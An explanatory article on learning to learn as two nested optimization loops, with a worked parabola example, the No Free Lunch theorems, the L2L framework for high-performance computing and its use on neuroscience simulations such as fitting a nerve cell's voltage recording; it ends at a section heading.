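# Learning to learn as two nested loops: optimizees, optimizers and the programs they run

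## The two loops and their parts

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, is a branch of machine learning in which one search process adjusts another. An ordinary learning program works on a single problem, improving by reading examples and changing some internal numbers. Whether and how quickly it improves depends on choices somebody made beforehand, such as how large each change should be. In learning to learn, a second, slower process makes those choices by running the program many times on many problems and keeping the choices that worked well across them.

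The usual motive for learning to learn is speed. Training a large neural network from scratch takes hours to months and often millions of examples, according to the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A learning procedure that already suits a type of problem might need only a handful of examples.

### One full cycle

A *task* is one problem together with a way of scoring attempts at it. Examples are a set of labelled images, a function to minimise, and a maze with a reward at the end. A *task family* is a collection of tasks plus the probability of drawing each one. Bohnstingl, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Neuromorphic Hardware learns to learn*, add that the tasks in a family should share some abstract structure, since otherwise nothing can carry over from one to the next.

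The *optimizee* is the program that runs in the inner loop, and it can be almost anything. *Exploring Hyper-Parameter Spaces of Neuroscience Models on High Performance Computers* (Klijn, Pérez Martín and colleagues, 2022) presents L2L, a software framework for this kind of search, and includes artificial neural networks, models of a single nerve cell and simulations of a whole brain among the possible optimizees. The program only has to finish with a *fitness*, a number (or a short vector of numbers) that measures how well the run went. Most machine-learning papers instead use a loss, where lower is better, and reversing its sign gives a fitness.

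A *hyper-parameter* is anything the outer loop sets before an inner run starts. Numbers that the inner run may change are ordinary parameters. Whether a number is a parameter or a hyper-parameter depends only on which loop sets it. A network's weights can be either, and some methods train part of a network in the inner loop and set the rest in the outer loop. The *outer-loop optimizer* is the algorithm that sets the hyper-parameters.

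One cycle then goes like this:

1. The outer-loop optimizer proposes a batch of candidate settings. The vocabulary comes from evolutionary computation: each candidate is an *individual* and the batch is a *generation*.
2. Each individual goes to its own copy of the optimizee, along with one or more tasks from the family.
3. The optimizee trains, simulates or plays for some number of steps. The hyper-parameters stay fixed throughout.
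4. The run ends in a fitness value, which goes back to the outer loop with the settings that produced it.
5. The outer-loop optimizer compares the fitness values and proposes the next generation.

The copies in step 2 don't depend on each other's results, so a supercomputer can run them all at once. Methods differ mostly in step 5. A genetic algorithm ranks the individuals and replaces the weak ones with variants of the strong ones. The cross-entropy method fits a probability distribution to the best individuals and draws the next generation from it. Both are gradient-free and use only the scores, not anything inside the optimizee. A gradient-based method instead differentiates the final score with respect to the hyper-parameters, through every step of the inner run, and follows that outer gradient.

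The number of hyper-parameters often determines which optimizer to use in the outer loop. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, say that random search can classically handle a few dozen hyper-parameters and model-based methods a few hundred, whereas outer gradients can handle about as many as the model has parameters. Gradients require a differentiable optimizee, which rules out many simulators and most physical hardware. Bohnstingl and colleagues, who worked with a chip, wanted a search method that could handle many dimensions and noisy scores with few evaluations. They found that the right choice depends on the task family.

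### What the outer loop maximises

Bohnstingl and colleagues write the goal as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\max_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \mathcal{F}}\left[ f(C;\Theta) \right].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the task family, $C$ is a task drawn from it, $\Theta$ stands for all the hyper-parameters, and $f(C;\Theta)$ is the fitness of a run on task $C$ with those settings. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, weighted by their probability.

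The formula looks tamer than it is, because $f$ includes the whole learning process. To evaluate it once, one has to start the optimizee, let it learn the task from the beginning, and score what comes out. Averaging over every task in a family is normally out of the question as well, so in practice the outer loop samples $N$ tasks and uses

$$\mathbb{E}_{C \sim \mathcal{F}}\left[ f(C;\Theta) \right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(C_i;\Theta).$$

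New tasks arrive each time, so facts about any one task are not useful for $\Theta$ to store. Bohnstingl and colleagues conclude that $\Theta$ can learn only what the tasks have in common. That seems right when there are many tasks, but with a small fixed set, an outer loop can overfit to its tasks just as an ordinary learner overfits to its examples.

The score also has to be computed on data that the inner loop has not used. Franceschi and colleagues split each task's data into a training part, which the inner loop uses, and a validation part, which only the outer loop uses. Their simplest case is ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty on large coefficients, and the hyper-parameter is the size of the penalty. If the outer loop scored the fit on the training part, it would always choose a penalty of zero, because any penalty worsens the fit to those points and can improve it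 only on points that the inner loop has not used.

### A family of two parabolas

An example small enough to solve by hand shows most of what goes on. Take the function $f(x) = \tfrac{a}{2}x^2$, a parabola with its lowest point at $x = 0$, where $a$ sets the steepness. (This $f$ is the function to minimise, so it plays the part of a loss.) The family has two tasks, $a = 1$ and $a = 4$, and both are equally likely. Every inner run starts at $x = 1$ and takes a single step of gradient descent: it measures the slope, $ax$, and moves downhill by $\alpha$ times that slope. The step size $\alpha$, or learning rate, is the only hyper-parameter. The run lands at $x = 1 - \alpha a$, with loss

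$$\ell(a;\alpha) = \frac{a}{2}\,(1-\alpha a)^2 .$$

On the gentle task, $\alpha = 1$ is perfect, since the step lands exactly on zero. On the steep task the perfect value is $\alpha = 0.25$. No single value does both. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the best compromise:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^3]} = \frac{1+16}{1+64} = \frac{17}{65} \approx 0.26 .$$

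| Step size $\alpha$ | Final loss, $a=1$ | Final loss, $a=4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no step at all) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.281 | 0 | 0.1406 |
| 17/65 | 0.273 | 0.004 | 0.1385 |
| 0.625 | 0.070 | 4.5 | 2.285 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

Klijn and colleagues describe the outer loop as a search for "generalized" parameters, and 17/65 is one. It is the best value for the two tasks together, though not for either alone. It is far from the midpoint of the two individual optima, 0.625, which does worse on average than not moving. Overshooting on a steep parabola does far more harm than moving too slowly on a gentle one, so the best compromise is close to the steep task's optimum of 0.25. It improves on 0.25 by only about 1.5 per cent. Nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding 1, the best value for the gentle task alone.

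The answer depends on the two functions and on how often each is drawn. If the family changes so that nine draws in ten are gentle, the same formula gives 25/73, about 0.34.

The best $\alpha$ also depends on the *horizon*, the number of inner steps before scoring. With two gradient steps instead of one, the best $\alpha$ for the original family rises to about 0.32. If the inner loop could run forever, every $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 would reach the bottom of both parabolas, so all of these values would score equally in the outer loop. Franceschi and colleagues make the more general point that a step size can count as a hyper-parameter only if the inner loop is a procedure with a definite number of steps, because a formula that assumes a perfect inner solution contains no step size.

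When the outer loop scores its candidates on randomly sampled tasks, the scores are noisy. With $N = 2$ tasks, both are gentle a quarter of the time, and $\alpha = 1$ then looks flawless. With $N = 10$, the chance that all of them are gentle drops to one in 1,024.

The setting $\alpha = 17/65$ carries over to tasks that resemble the original family but can increase the loss on others. On a parabola outside the original pair, with $a = 2$, one step cuts the loss from 1 to 0.23. A step size of 0.25 would cut it to 0.25, and a step size of 1 would leave it unchanged. At $a = 10$, one step with $\alpha = 17/65$ raises the loss from 5 to 13. The step increases the loss whenever $a$ exceeds about 7.6.

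An outer loop can find this value without any algebra. A gradient-free search might try 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, get average losses of 0.56, 0.14, 1.06 and 9, and draw its next candidates from around 0.25. A search that uses the outer gradient could start at $\alpha = 0$, where the average loss has slope $-8.5$, and take one outer step of size 0.03 to arrive at 0.255. Someone still has to choose that step size, and a value above roughly 0.06 would make the outer loop diverge. Real systems also require this choice. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) trained an update rule with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, and chose Adam's learning rate by random search.

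### Three things with the same shape

Many searches have two loops but do not count as learning to learn in any strong sense. It helps to ask whether the optimizee learns during its run, and what the outer loop's result is meant to work on afterwards.

In *parameter search* the optimizee doesn't learn. For example, a neuroscientist has a brain simulation with unknown constants and wants its activity to match a recording. The outer loop proposes constants, the simulation runs, and the fitness measures how close the match is. In the parabola example, the outer loop would propose $x$ directly and read off the loss. Klijn and colleagues are a little inconsistent about whether the optimizee has to learn. At one point they define it as an algorithm with learning capabilities, but they also list finding the settings that produce a given network activity as one of its tasks, and their software accepts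 any program that returns a fitness. So a tool named for "learning to learn" is also used for a good deal of work in which the optimizee doesn't learn.

In *hyper-parameter tuning* the optimizee does learn, but only one task. Examples are choosing $\alpha$ for the steep parabola alone and choosing the ridge penalty for one dataset. The end product is the trained model, and the hyper-parameter is a means of getting it.

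*Learning to learn in the strict sense* reverses that. For Franceschi and colleagues, the final goal is now a good setting of the hyper-parameters, and the models trained along the way are only a means to it. Those models can be discarded. The setting must then work well on tasks from the family that the outer loop never used. Running the outer loop on some tasks is *meta-training*, and judging the result on others is *meta-testing*.

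Tuning and learning to learn can be written in the same mathematical form. *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) gives one formula for both, with an average over tasks that disappears when there is only one task. *Meta-Learning Parameterized First-Order Optimizers using Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2023) goes further and treats everyday learning-rate selection as an approximate instance of meta-learning. That is fair as a description of their form, but the distinction is still useful because a good score on one task is little evidence of performance on the next. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) reaches the same conclusion in theory for learners in general. It finds that an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a learner brings to its data, is likely to be specific to a task if it is extracted from that task alone.

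*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) reports Sebastian Thrun's definition of learning to learn, under which a learner's performance on tasks from a family improves with the number of tasks seen. In ordinary learning, performance improves with the number of examples from one task. The survey also notes that Thrun's definition covers several related methods, including transfer learning, that people don't usually count as learning to learn. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) gives a formal counterpart. It bounds how many tasks, and how many examples of each, a learner must see before what it has extracted will, with high probability, contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment.

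Researchers still use the term "meta-learning" loosely. Van Duijn and colleagues describe transfer learning, which trains a network on one task and then adapts it to another, as meta-learning with a single base task. This hardly meets Thrun's criterion, because the number of base tasks never grows.

Test functions can also be unseen to different degrees. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) trained networks that learn while their weights stay fixed. In their account, meta-learning differs from ordinary learning only in that the training examples come from many mappings instead of one. One family of functions they used was the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. Meta-training went through 100 instances of these functions, so practically any function in the test data had already come up. Another family was quadratic functions with coefficients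 anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, where a freshly drawn test function would be new. Both tests used separately generated data, but success on the quadratics is better evidence of learning to learn.

### Two meanings of "optimizer"

Anyone who reads the L2L work next to the work on learned update rules will trip over this word. Andrychowicz and colleagues start from ordinary gradient descent and replace its hand-written step with a trainable function $g$:

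$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi).$$

They call $g$ the optimizer. It acts at every step of the inner loop, and the outer loop trains its parameters $\phi$. In the L2L software, the optimizer is instead the outer search, such as a genetic algorithm.

The meaning of "optimizee" changes with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues use the word for the function $f$ that the rule is meant to minimise, while Klijn and colleagues use it for the entire inner program, which would include the rule.

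| Role | Andrychowicz and colleagues | Klijn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slow search over settings | gradient descent on $\phi$ | optimizer |
| What the slow search sets | optimizer parameters $\phi$ | hyper-parameters |
| Update rule inside the inner loop | optimizer | part of the optimizee |
| What the update rule acts on | optimizee | part of the optimizee |

Klijn and colleagues even mix the two usages when they review earlier research. They say that Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the optimizee's optimizer with a recurrent network, which is the inner-loop sense, but a sentence or two later they call a closely related network an "outer-loop optimizer". Two longer names avoid this confusion. The *outer-loop optimizer* is the slow search, and a *learned optimizer* is a trainable update rule that works in the inner loop. In the parabola example, a learned optimizer would replace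 the fixed recipe "move by $\alpha$ times the slope", and $\phi$ would replace $\alpha$.

### Where the idea came from

The two-loop form is older than the name. In the 1970s, John Holland's "reproductive plans", later called genetic algorithms, had parameters that somebody had to set. Cavicchio devised a "meta-plan" to adjust them during a run. Mercer and Sampson (1978), in *Adaptive Search Using a Reproductive Meta‐Plan*, found limitations in Cavicchio's scheme and made the meta-plan itself a reproductive plan, so that one evolutionary search tuned another. This improved the lower search in their experiments. The work did not require a learner in the inner loop, so by the distinctions above it counts as tuning.

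Schmidhuber (1987) introduced learning to this line of work in a diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. Schmidhuber argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and saw no reason to stop after one such level. Schmidhuber conceded that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available computers were too weak to make one likely, and described the thesis as more inspiration than practical guidance.

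The topic got its name and first theory in the 1990s, and in 1998 Thrun and Lorien Pratt edited a collection, *Learning to Learn*, that later authors routinely cite as the starting point. Much of the early work on neural networks used evolution to search for learning rules. Younger and two colleagues objected that genetic search becomes intractable for large networks because it requires too many computations. In 2001 the same three researchers used gradient descent in the outer loop instead, and Hochreiter was first author on a companion paper. Andrychowicz and colleagues say their method builds directly on that work, with changes to let it scale to larger problems. But evolution remains the natural choice when the optimizee has no gradient.

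### Why the choice of family matters

In the parabola example, the family fixed the answer. Some restriction on the family is unavoidable, as Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They considered algorithms that search a finite space for a good point by evaluating points one at a time, without repeats. They proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions on that space, even if one of them searches at random or climbs when it should descend.

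A small example shows why. Suppose a function assigns a value of 0 or 1 to each of three points, so there are eight possible functions. After one point is evaluated, four functions remain possible, whatever its value. At each of the other two points, half of these four functions have the value 0 and half have the value 1. The first evaluation therefore gives no information about where to look next, so no rule for choosing the next point can beat any other.

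If the family $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function with equal probability, and $\Theta$ controls a search of this kind, then $\mathbb{E}_{C \sim \mathcal{F}}[f(C;\Theta)]$ has the same value for every $\Theta$, so the outer loop cannot improve on the $\Theta$ it starts with. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that specialising to a subclass of problems is the only way to do better in general. They offer learned optimizers as a way to specialise automatically, by training on example problems to find what they share. Wolpert and Macready similarly say that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the probability distribution over the problems it meets.

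It is less clear how much the theorem proves about practical learning to learn. It covers searches that use only the function's values. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that exploit known structure in the cost function, and a rule that also receives gradients seems to fall outside the theorem as stated, although the intuition probably still holds. The uniform average is also strange, because nearly all the functions in it are patternless noise that nobody would want to optimise.

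*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) discusses a sharper version, in which all algorithms perform equally on a uniform average over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which point gets which value, for any function in the set, always gives another function in the set. A family of parabolas doesn't meet this condition, because shuffling a parabola's values usually gives a jagged function that isn't a parabola. One step size can therefore be better than another for such a family, as 17/65 is.

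The theorem doesn't determine which family to choose, or how well a setting will work outside it. Wolpert and Macready warn against drawing broad conclusions from how an algorithm "with a particular parameter setting" performs on a few sample problems. The step size of 17/65 came from two parabolas, and at $a = 10$ it more than doubles the loss.

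## The L2L software: turning any program into an optimizee

L2L is a free Python framework that closely follows the two-loop structure. The user supplies the optimizee and picks an outer-loop optimizer from a list, and L2L runs the loops on a laptop or a supercomputer.

### From Graz to Jülich

Work on the L2L software started at Graz University of Technology, in an institute that also took part in the chip experiments of Bohnstingl and colleagues. The original repository was created on 28 February 2017 and last changed in July 2021, according to the *Learning to Learn* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

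Researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany developed the framework further. Yegenoglu, Subramoney and colleagues (2022) give the main account of it in *Exploring Parameter and Hyper-Parameter Spaces of Neuroscience Models on High Performance Computers*, the journal version of the paper by Klijn and colleagues. They credit Alper Yegenoglu, Anand Subramoney, Wouter Klijn and Sandra Diaz-Pier with both designing and writing the framework. Yegenoglu's doctoral thesis also has a chapter on it. EBRAINS's *L2L* (2023), a tutorial page on a European platform for brain research, covers running the framework locally and on remote supercomputers.

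The L2L software is still under development. Version 2.0.0b0 of the package L2LforHPC appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python software, on 30 October 2025, and is the only release in PyPI's *recent updates for L2LforHPC* (2025). The package's PyPI page still carries a notice that the framework is in beta, more than eight years after the first repository. The basic design has changed little in that time. L2L's *Optimizer Base Module*, a page of the old Graz documentation, lists the same arguments for an outer-loop optimizer as the current manual.

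### What a program has to provide

An optimizee in L2L is a Python class with two required methods and an optional one. (In L2L's *Overview*, the main page of the current documentation, the words "four mandatory methods" precede a list of two.)

The first method, `create_individual()`, names the parameters that the outer loop will set and gives each a valid random starting value. L2L calls it once for every member of the first generation. The second, `simulate()`, runs the program with one individual's values and returns the fitness. The optional `bounding_func()` clips parameters to an allowed range. Without it, a search that adds random noise to its candidates could easily produce a negative delay between two simulated nerve cells, which no simulator could run.

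The family of two parabolas from the previous section fits into a few lines:

```python
def create_individual(self):
    return {"alpha": random.uniform(0, 1)}

def simulate(self, traj):
    alpha = traj.individual.alpha
    losses = [a / 2 * (1 - alpha * a) ** 2 for a in (1, 4)]
    return (-sum(losses) / 2,)

def bounding_func(self, individual):
    individual["alpha"] = min(max(individual["alpha"], 0), 1)
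    return individual
```

With a step size of 0.25, `simulate()` returns −0.1406. The minus sign is there because L2L's optimizers maximise by default. The trailing comma makes the result a tuple (a fixed list of values in Python), which L2L requires even for a single number. The sketch omits the class's constructor, which must register the name `alpha` with the framework.

The average over the two tasks is inside `simulate()`, because the user put it there. L2L has no separate object for a task or a task family. Yeğenoğlu (2023), in *Gradient-Free Optimization of Artificial and Biological Networks using Learning to Learn*, the thesis mentioned above, writes the goal of the outer loop (in slightly different notation) as

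$$(m^*, \theta^*) = \arg\min_{m,\,\theta}\; L(m, \theta, d_{\text{train}}, d_{\text{test}}),$$

where $m$ is the learning algorithm, $\theta$ its hyper-parameters, and $L$ the loss on test data after training on $d_{\text{train}}$. The choice of algorithm thus becomes one more hyper-parameter. But the formula contains no average over tasks, so by the earlier distinctions it describes tuning. A user who wants learning to learn in the strict sense has to draw several tasks inside `simulate()` and arrange the meta-testing separately. The framework supports this but doesn't enforce it.

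`simulate()` can leave the computing to another program. Yegenoglu and colleagues optimised an ant colony in NetLogo, a program for simulating populations of agents. Their optimizee writes the parameters to a file, starts NetLogo from the command line, waits for it to finish and reads the fitness from another file. A second version of L2L's *API Reference* includes an optimizee that uses quantum annealing, a form of quantum computing, to find communities in a network.

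### One generation from start to finish

A second file, the run script, starts everything. It specifies the optimizee, the optimizer, their options and where to store results. It also contains the command that launches each run, which on a laptop is just `python`. On a supercomputer the command goes through SLURM, a scheduler that assigns processors to waiting jobs, and the template in Yeğenoğlu's thesis requests one task on eight cores. In the 2022 version, a cut-down copy of JUBE, a benchmarking tool from Jülich, wrote the job script and submitted it to SLURM.

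The optimizer then calls `create_individual()` until it has a full population. It stores the individuals in the *trajectory*, a container that keeps every parameter value and result from the experiment. The trajectory also connects the two loops, since the optimizee reads from it the parameters that the optimizer puts there.

In L2L's source code, a component called the runner starts a set of workers, which are long-lived processes that each execute one individual at a time. The runner saves the optimizee and the generation's parameters to files and sends each worker the number of an individual. The worker loads the files, calls `simulate()`, saves the fitness in a results file and reports back. The runner then sends it the next individual's number, if any remain.

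Users set the maximum number of workers, and the default is 32. In the documentation's example, a user has 100 cores and each individual needs 50, so at most two workers can run at once. A population of 32 would then take sixteen rounds.

Once every individual has finished, the runner collects the results files and passes the fitness values to the optimizer's `post_process()` method, which contains the search algorithm. The method builds a new population from the old one and its fitness values and adds it to the trajectory. The cycle then repeats. If the method adds no new population, the experiment ends.

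Each of the runner's workers pauses for at least five seconds when it picks up an individual. This delay is negligible next to a brain simulation, but the parabola example would spend practically all its time waiting. By default, the runner is also written to restart an individual that reports an error, using the same parameters. This helps if the error came from a temporary machine fault. If the parameters themselves crash the simulator, the restart will presumably crash too, so it seems safer for `simulate()` to catch the failure and return a very low fitness.

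### Several scores at once

One score is often not enough. Someone fitting a model nerve cell to a recording may want it to match both the average voltage and the spikes. `simulate()` can return a score for each, and the run script then supplies their weights. L2L multiplies each score by its weight, so weights of (1.0, 0.5) leave the first score unchanged and halve the second.

Suppose a search adds up weighted scores, and one candidate scores (0.8, 0.2) while another scores (0.5, 0.7). With weights of 1 and 0.5, the first candidate gets 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the second gets 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, so the first wins. If both weights are 1, the totals are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second wins.

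A weight of 0.5 makes the second score half as important as the first only if the two have similar scales. If the second score runs into the thousands while the first is small, the second still dominates. According to *Optimizers*, L2L's manual page for the outer loop, a negative weight makes the optimizer minimise that score. In the parabola example, the user could return the plain loss and set the weight to −1.

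### What the separation buys

L2L's optimizers receive only parameters and fitness values, and the optimizee contains nothing about the search method. Engineers call this arrangement a *black box*.

This is why the inner program can be in any language and use any simulator, and why the search methods can be swapped. Most of L2L's optimizers treat an individual as a list of numbers, and the framework has helper functions that convert the named parameters to a list and back. The user can replace a genetic algorithm with simulated annealing by changing a few lines of the run script, without changing the optimizee.

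L2L's ensemble Kalman filter needs more than the fitness from the optimizee. It moves a group of candidate settings towards values whose outputs match a known target, so it also needs the model's outputs and the correct answers. When Yegenoglu and colleagues used it to train a network on handwritten digits, their optimizee had to send the network's outputs along with the fitness. They say that the search methods treated the simulations as black boxes in all their examples, but this is an exaggeration for the Kalman filter.

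The separation also suits parallel runs, though the next generation can't begin until the slowest individual has finished.

### What it costs

The main drawback is that the optimizee provides no gradient. L2L is described as a gradient-free framework, but it does offer gradient descent, for which the optimizer must estimate the slope from fitness values alone. L2L's *API Reference* lists an exploration step size and a number of random steps among the settings for the stochastic version, which suggests that the optimizer tries points near the current one and compares their scores.

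This works well on the parabolas. Runs at step sizes of 0 and 0.01 give average losses of 1.25 and 1.167, so the estimated slope is about −8.3, close to the exact −8.5. That took two runs for one parameter. With 1,000 parameters, changing each one separately would take 1,001 runs for a single step of the search. Using random directions takes fewer runs but gives a noisier estimate. If the program were differentiable, one could get all 1,000 slopes with a small multiple of the computation needed for one run.

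García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, describe the general trade-off similarly: gradient-free methods are computationally lighter but usually need more samples. In L2L, each sample is a complete simulation, which may take minutes. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

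A less obvious problem is scale. In 2022 L2L did not normalise parameters, and one of its example models had some parameters of around 100 and others of around 0.0000001. Random noise sized for the first kind is about a billion times too large for the second. After clipping, nearly every candidate would sit at one end of the small parameter's range. Yegenoglu and colleagues worked around this with a simple fix inside the optimizee, though users have to know to add it. The search handles only numbers between 0 and 1, and the optimizee rescales each one to its proper range. For a voltage between −70 and −30 millivolts, a value of 0.25 becomes −60.

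Supercomputers usually limit how long a job may last, so the software must save its state if a long search is to continue later. This is called checkpointing. In 2022, L2L had only preliminary support for it, and users had to add routines to the run script to reload an earlier run. According to L2L's documentation, checkpointing in the current version works only for genetic algorithms.

### Choosing a search method

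Yegenoglu and colleagues list nine search methods. They decline to recommend one in general, and say that the choice depends on experience, familiarity with the task and some trial and error. They do offer pointers for most of the nine:

| Search method | Advice from Yegenoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Efficient if the fitness varies smoothly, ideally with a single optimum; copes with many parameters |
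| Ensemble Kalman filter | Fast, adequate results where gradients are unavailable and there are several optima; copes with many parameters |
| Genetic algorithm | Broad exploration when little is known about the solutions; tens to thousands of parameters |
| Evolution strategies | Similar in kind to genetic algorithms; others have trained large game-playing networks with them |
| Natural evolution strategies | Few or many parameters, including problems with several optima |
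| Cross-entropy | Quick to converge; noisy scores and large parameter spaces |
| Simulated annealing | First exploration of a large space; depends heavily on the schedule for narrowing the search |
| Grid search | Small ranges about which nothing is known |
| Parallel tempering | No specific advice |

Grid search tries every combination of values, so it takes much longer with each added parameter. Five parameters with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations. At one minute per run and 100 runs in parallel, testing them all would take about 22 days.

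This advice comes from experience with a handful of projects, and the article doesn't compare the methods systematically. The closest it comes is a remark that a genetic algorithm gave reasonable results on the digit network, which has 28,800 adjustable weights, but did worse than the Kalman filter. The article doesn't show the data, but the result fits the advice, since 28,800 is well above the range suggested for genetic algorithms.

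The available optimizers have changed somewhat since then. The current API reference has no entry for the Kalman filter or parallel tempering, but it adds FACE, an adaptive variant of cross-entropy. It also doesn't list two additions planned in 2022, a Bayesian optimizer and a neural network that would propose the next settings.

### Other tools for the same job

The neuroscience tool most similar to L2L is BluePyOpt, which was originally built to fit models of single nerve cells. It takes its search algorithms from DEAP, a Python library for evolutionary computation, and L2L's genetic algorithm is also a wrapper around DEAP.

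Yegenoglu and colleagues see the inner loop as the main difference between L2L and BluePyOpt, but L2L's wider choice of search methods and its direct link to the job scheduler look like better reasons to prefer it. They say BluePyOpt can optimise any simulator that Python can call but only executes targets written in Python, whereas L2L also takes programs in other languages. This contrast seems weaker than they suggest, because an L2L optimizee is also a Python class and runs NetLogo through Python's ordinary facility for starting other programs. A BluePyOpt user could presumably write a similar wrapper.

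General tuning libraries also overlap with L2L. Hyperactive's *Gradient-Free Optimizers* lists genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and parallel tempering, along with methods that L2L lacks, such as particle swarms and differential evolution. Users pass a search space to the optimizer, whereas L2L's users write one function that draws a random individual and another that clips it. This makes L2L more flexible, because the starting values can come from any procedure. But an optimizer that receives the ranges explicitly could rescale the parameters itself, while L2L leaves rescaling to the user.

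*learn2learn* (Arnold, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) is a different library, a toolkit for meta-learning research whose code examples also use the abbreviation "l2l". It builds on PyTorch, a standard package for neural networks, and uses the outer gradient. One example on Ecosyste.ms copies a network, trains the copy briefly on one task, measures the copy's loss on an evaluation, and differentiates that loss with respect to the original network's weights. For a differentiable network, this avoids most of the computation that blind search needs, but it wouldn't work for the NetLogo ant simulation, which isn't differentiable.

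In all of these tools, a person still picks the outer search method. *MetaBox-V2* (2025) presents a platform for training the search method itself. Its inner loop runs an optimizer on a black-box problem, and its outer loop uses reinforcement learning, evolution or gradients to adjust how that optimizer behaves. The platform includes 23 recent methods for comparison, and its parallel execution cuts training and testing time by a factor of 10 to 40. In L2L's terms, such an optimizer would move from the outer loop into `simulate()`. Yeğenoğlu's thesis does the same on a small scale, using a genetic algorithm in the outer loop to set the hyper-parameters of a Kalman filter that trains a network in the inner loop.

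## Five neuroscience simulations as optimizees

Yegenoglu and colleagues demonstrate L2L on five simulations, ranging from a single nerve cell to a whole brain. Three of them contain a *spiking network*, whose simulated nerve cells communicate through brief pulses of voltage called spikes, as real ones do. Each optimizee has the same three functions as the parabola example, but the outer loop sets between two and 28,800 numbers, depending on the simulation.

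| Simulation | What the outer loop sets | Search method | Individuals | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that reads digits | 28,800 weights | Ensemble Kalman filter | 98 | 320 |
| Single nerve cell | Constants of the cell's ion channels | Genetic algorithm | 100 | 200 |
| Colony of 15 ants | 250 weights and 250 delays | Genetic algorithm | 98 | 800 |
| Whole brain, 76 regions | 2 constants | Multi-gradient ascent | 4, with 1,024 simulations each | 116 |
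| Mountain Car | 315 weights | Genetic algorithm | 32 | 400 |

### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm treats each individual as a list of numbers, such as the weights of a network. One generation goes like this:

1. The optimizee runs every individual and returns its fitness.
2. The algorithm chooses parents. A common way is a tournament: draw a few individuals at random, keep the fittest, and repeat until there are enough parents.
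3. Crossover swaps parts of two parents. If the parents are (2, −5, 7, 1) and (4, 3, −6, 0), a cut in the middle gives the children (2, −5, −6, 0) and (4, 3, 7, 1).
4. Mutation adds random noise to some of the children's values, which lets the search reach values that no parent had.
5. The bounding function clips any value outside its range, and the children become the next generation.

L2L also keeps a "Hall of Fame" of the best individuals so far. If a generation performs poorly, the search can breed from these instead.

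A tournament uses only the order of the fitness values, so doubling every score wouldn't change which candidates win. The fitness function has to rank candidates correctly, even early in a search, when all of them are bad. Much of the work in these simulations went into finding a fitness function that does this.

### Fitting a nerve cell to a recording

The simulator Arbor represents a nerve cell as a tree of electrical cables with ion channels, the pores that let current through the cell's membrane. Researchers can usually determine a cell's shape and the types of channel it has, but not the constants that govern the channels. Yegenoglu and colleagues took a cell from the Allen Cell Database and a recording of its voltage while a current flowed into it, then used L2L to search for constants that would reproduce the recording.

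Their first fitness was the squared difference between the two voltages, with a minus sign because the search maximises:

$$L(P) = -\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[U_{\text{ref}}(t\tau) - U_{\text{sim}}(P, t\tau)\right]^2 .$$

Here $P$ is the set of constants, $U_{\text{ref}}$ the recorded voltage, $U_{\text{sim}}$ the simulated one, and $\tau$ the time between samples. The search found its best result after roughly 50 generations and improved little after that. The simulated cell had the right average voltage but didn't spike.

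Squared error makes this outcome likely. Suppose the recording sits at −60 millivolts except for five spikes, each one sample long and 90 millivolts high. A simulated cell that stays at −60 millivolts is wrong at five samples, for a total squared error of 40,500. A cell that fires five perfect spikes, each slightly late, is wrong at ten samples, for a total of 81,000. The second cell is the better model, but the fitness ranks it below the silent one.

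Counting spikes might seem the natural remedy. Klijn and colleagues point out a difficulty with it: the cell spikes only in a narrow band of parameter values, so nearly every candidate would score zero and the search would have nothing to follow. The journal version uses two scores instead:

$$L(P,I) = \left|\langle U_{\text{ref}}\rangle - \langle U_{\text{sim}}\rangle\right|, \qquad S(P,I) = \langle U_{\text{ref}} - U_{\text{sim}}\rangle_{U_{\text{ref}}>\sigma}.$$

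$I$ is the injected current and the angle brackets are averages over time. The second average covers only the moments when the recorded voltage is above a threshold $\sigma$, that is, during spikes. Both scores measure error, so lower is better. A candidate whose voltage rises at the right moments does better on the second score than one whose voltage stays flat, so this score can guide the search before any candidate spikes. A cell stuck at a high voltage would also do well on the second score, but it would do badly on the first.

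With this fitness, the best cell after 100 generations did spike, though its voltage still differed from the recording. Yegenoglu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and admit that it doesn't reach the desired configuration in a reasonable time. They expect to add features to the fitness, such as resting voltage and average spike frequency.

### A later neuron with many scores

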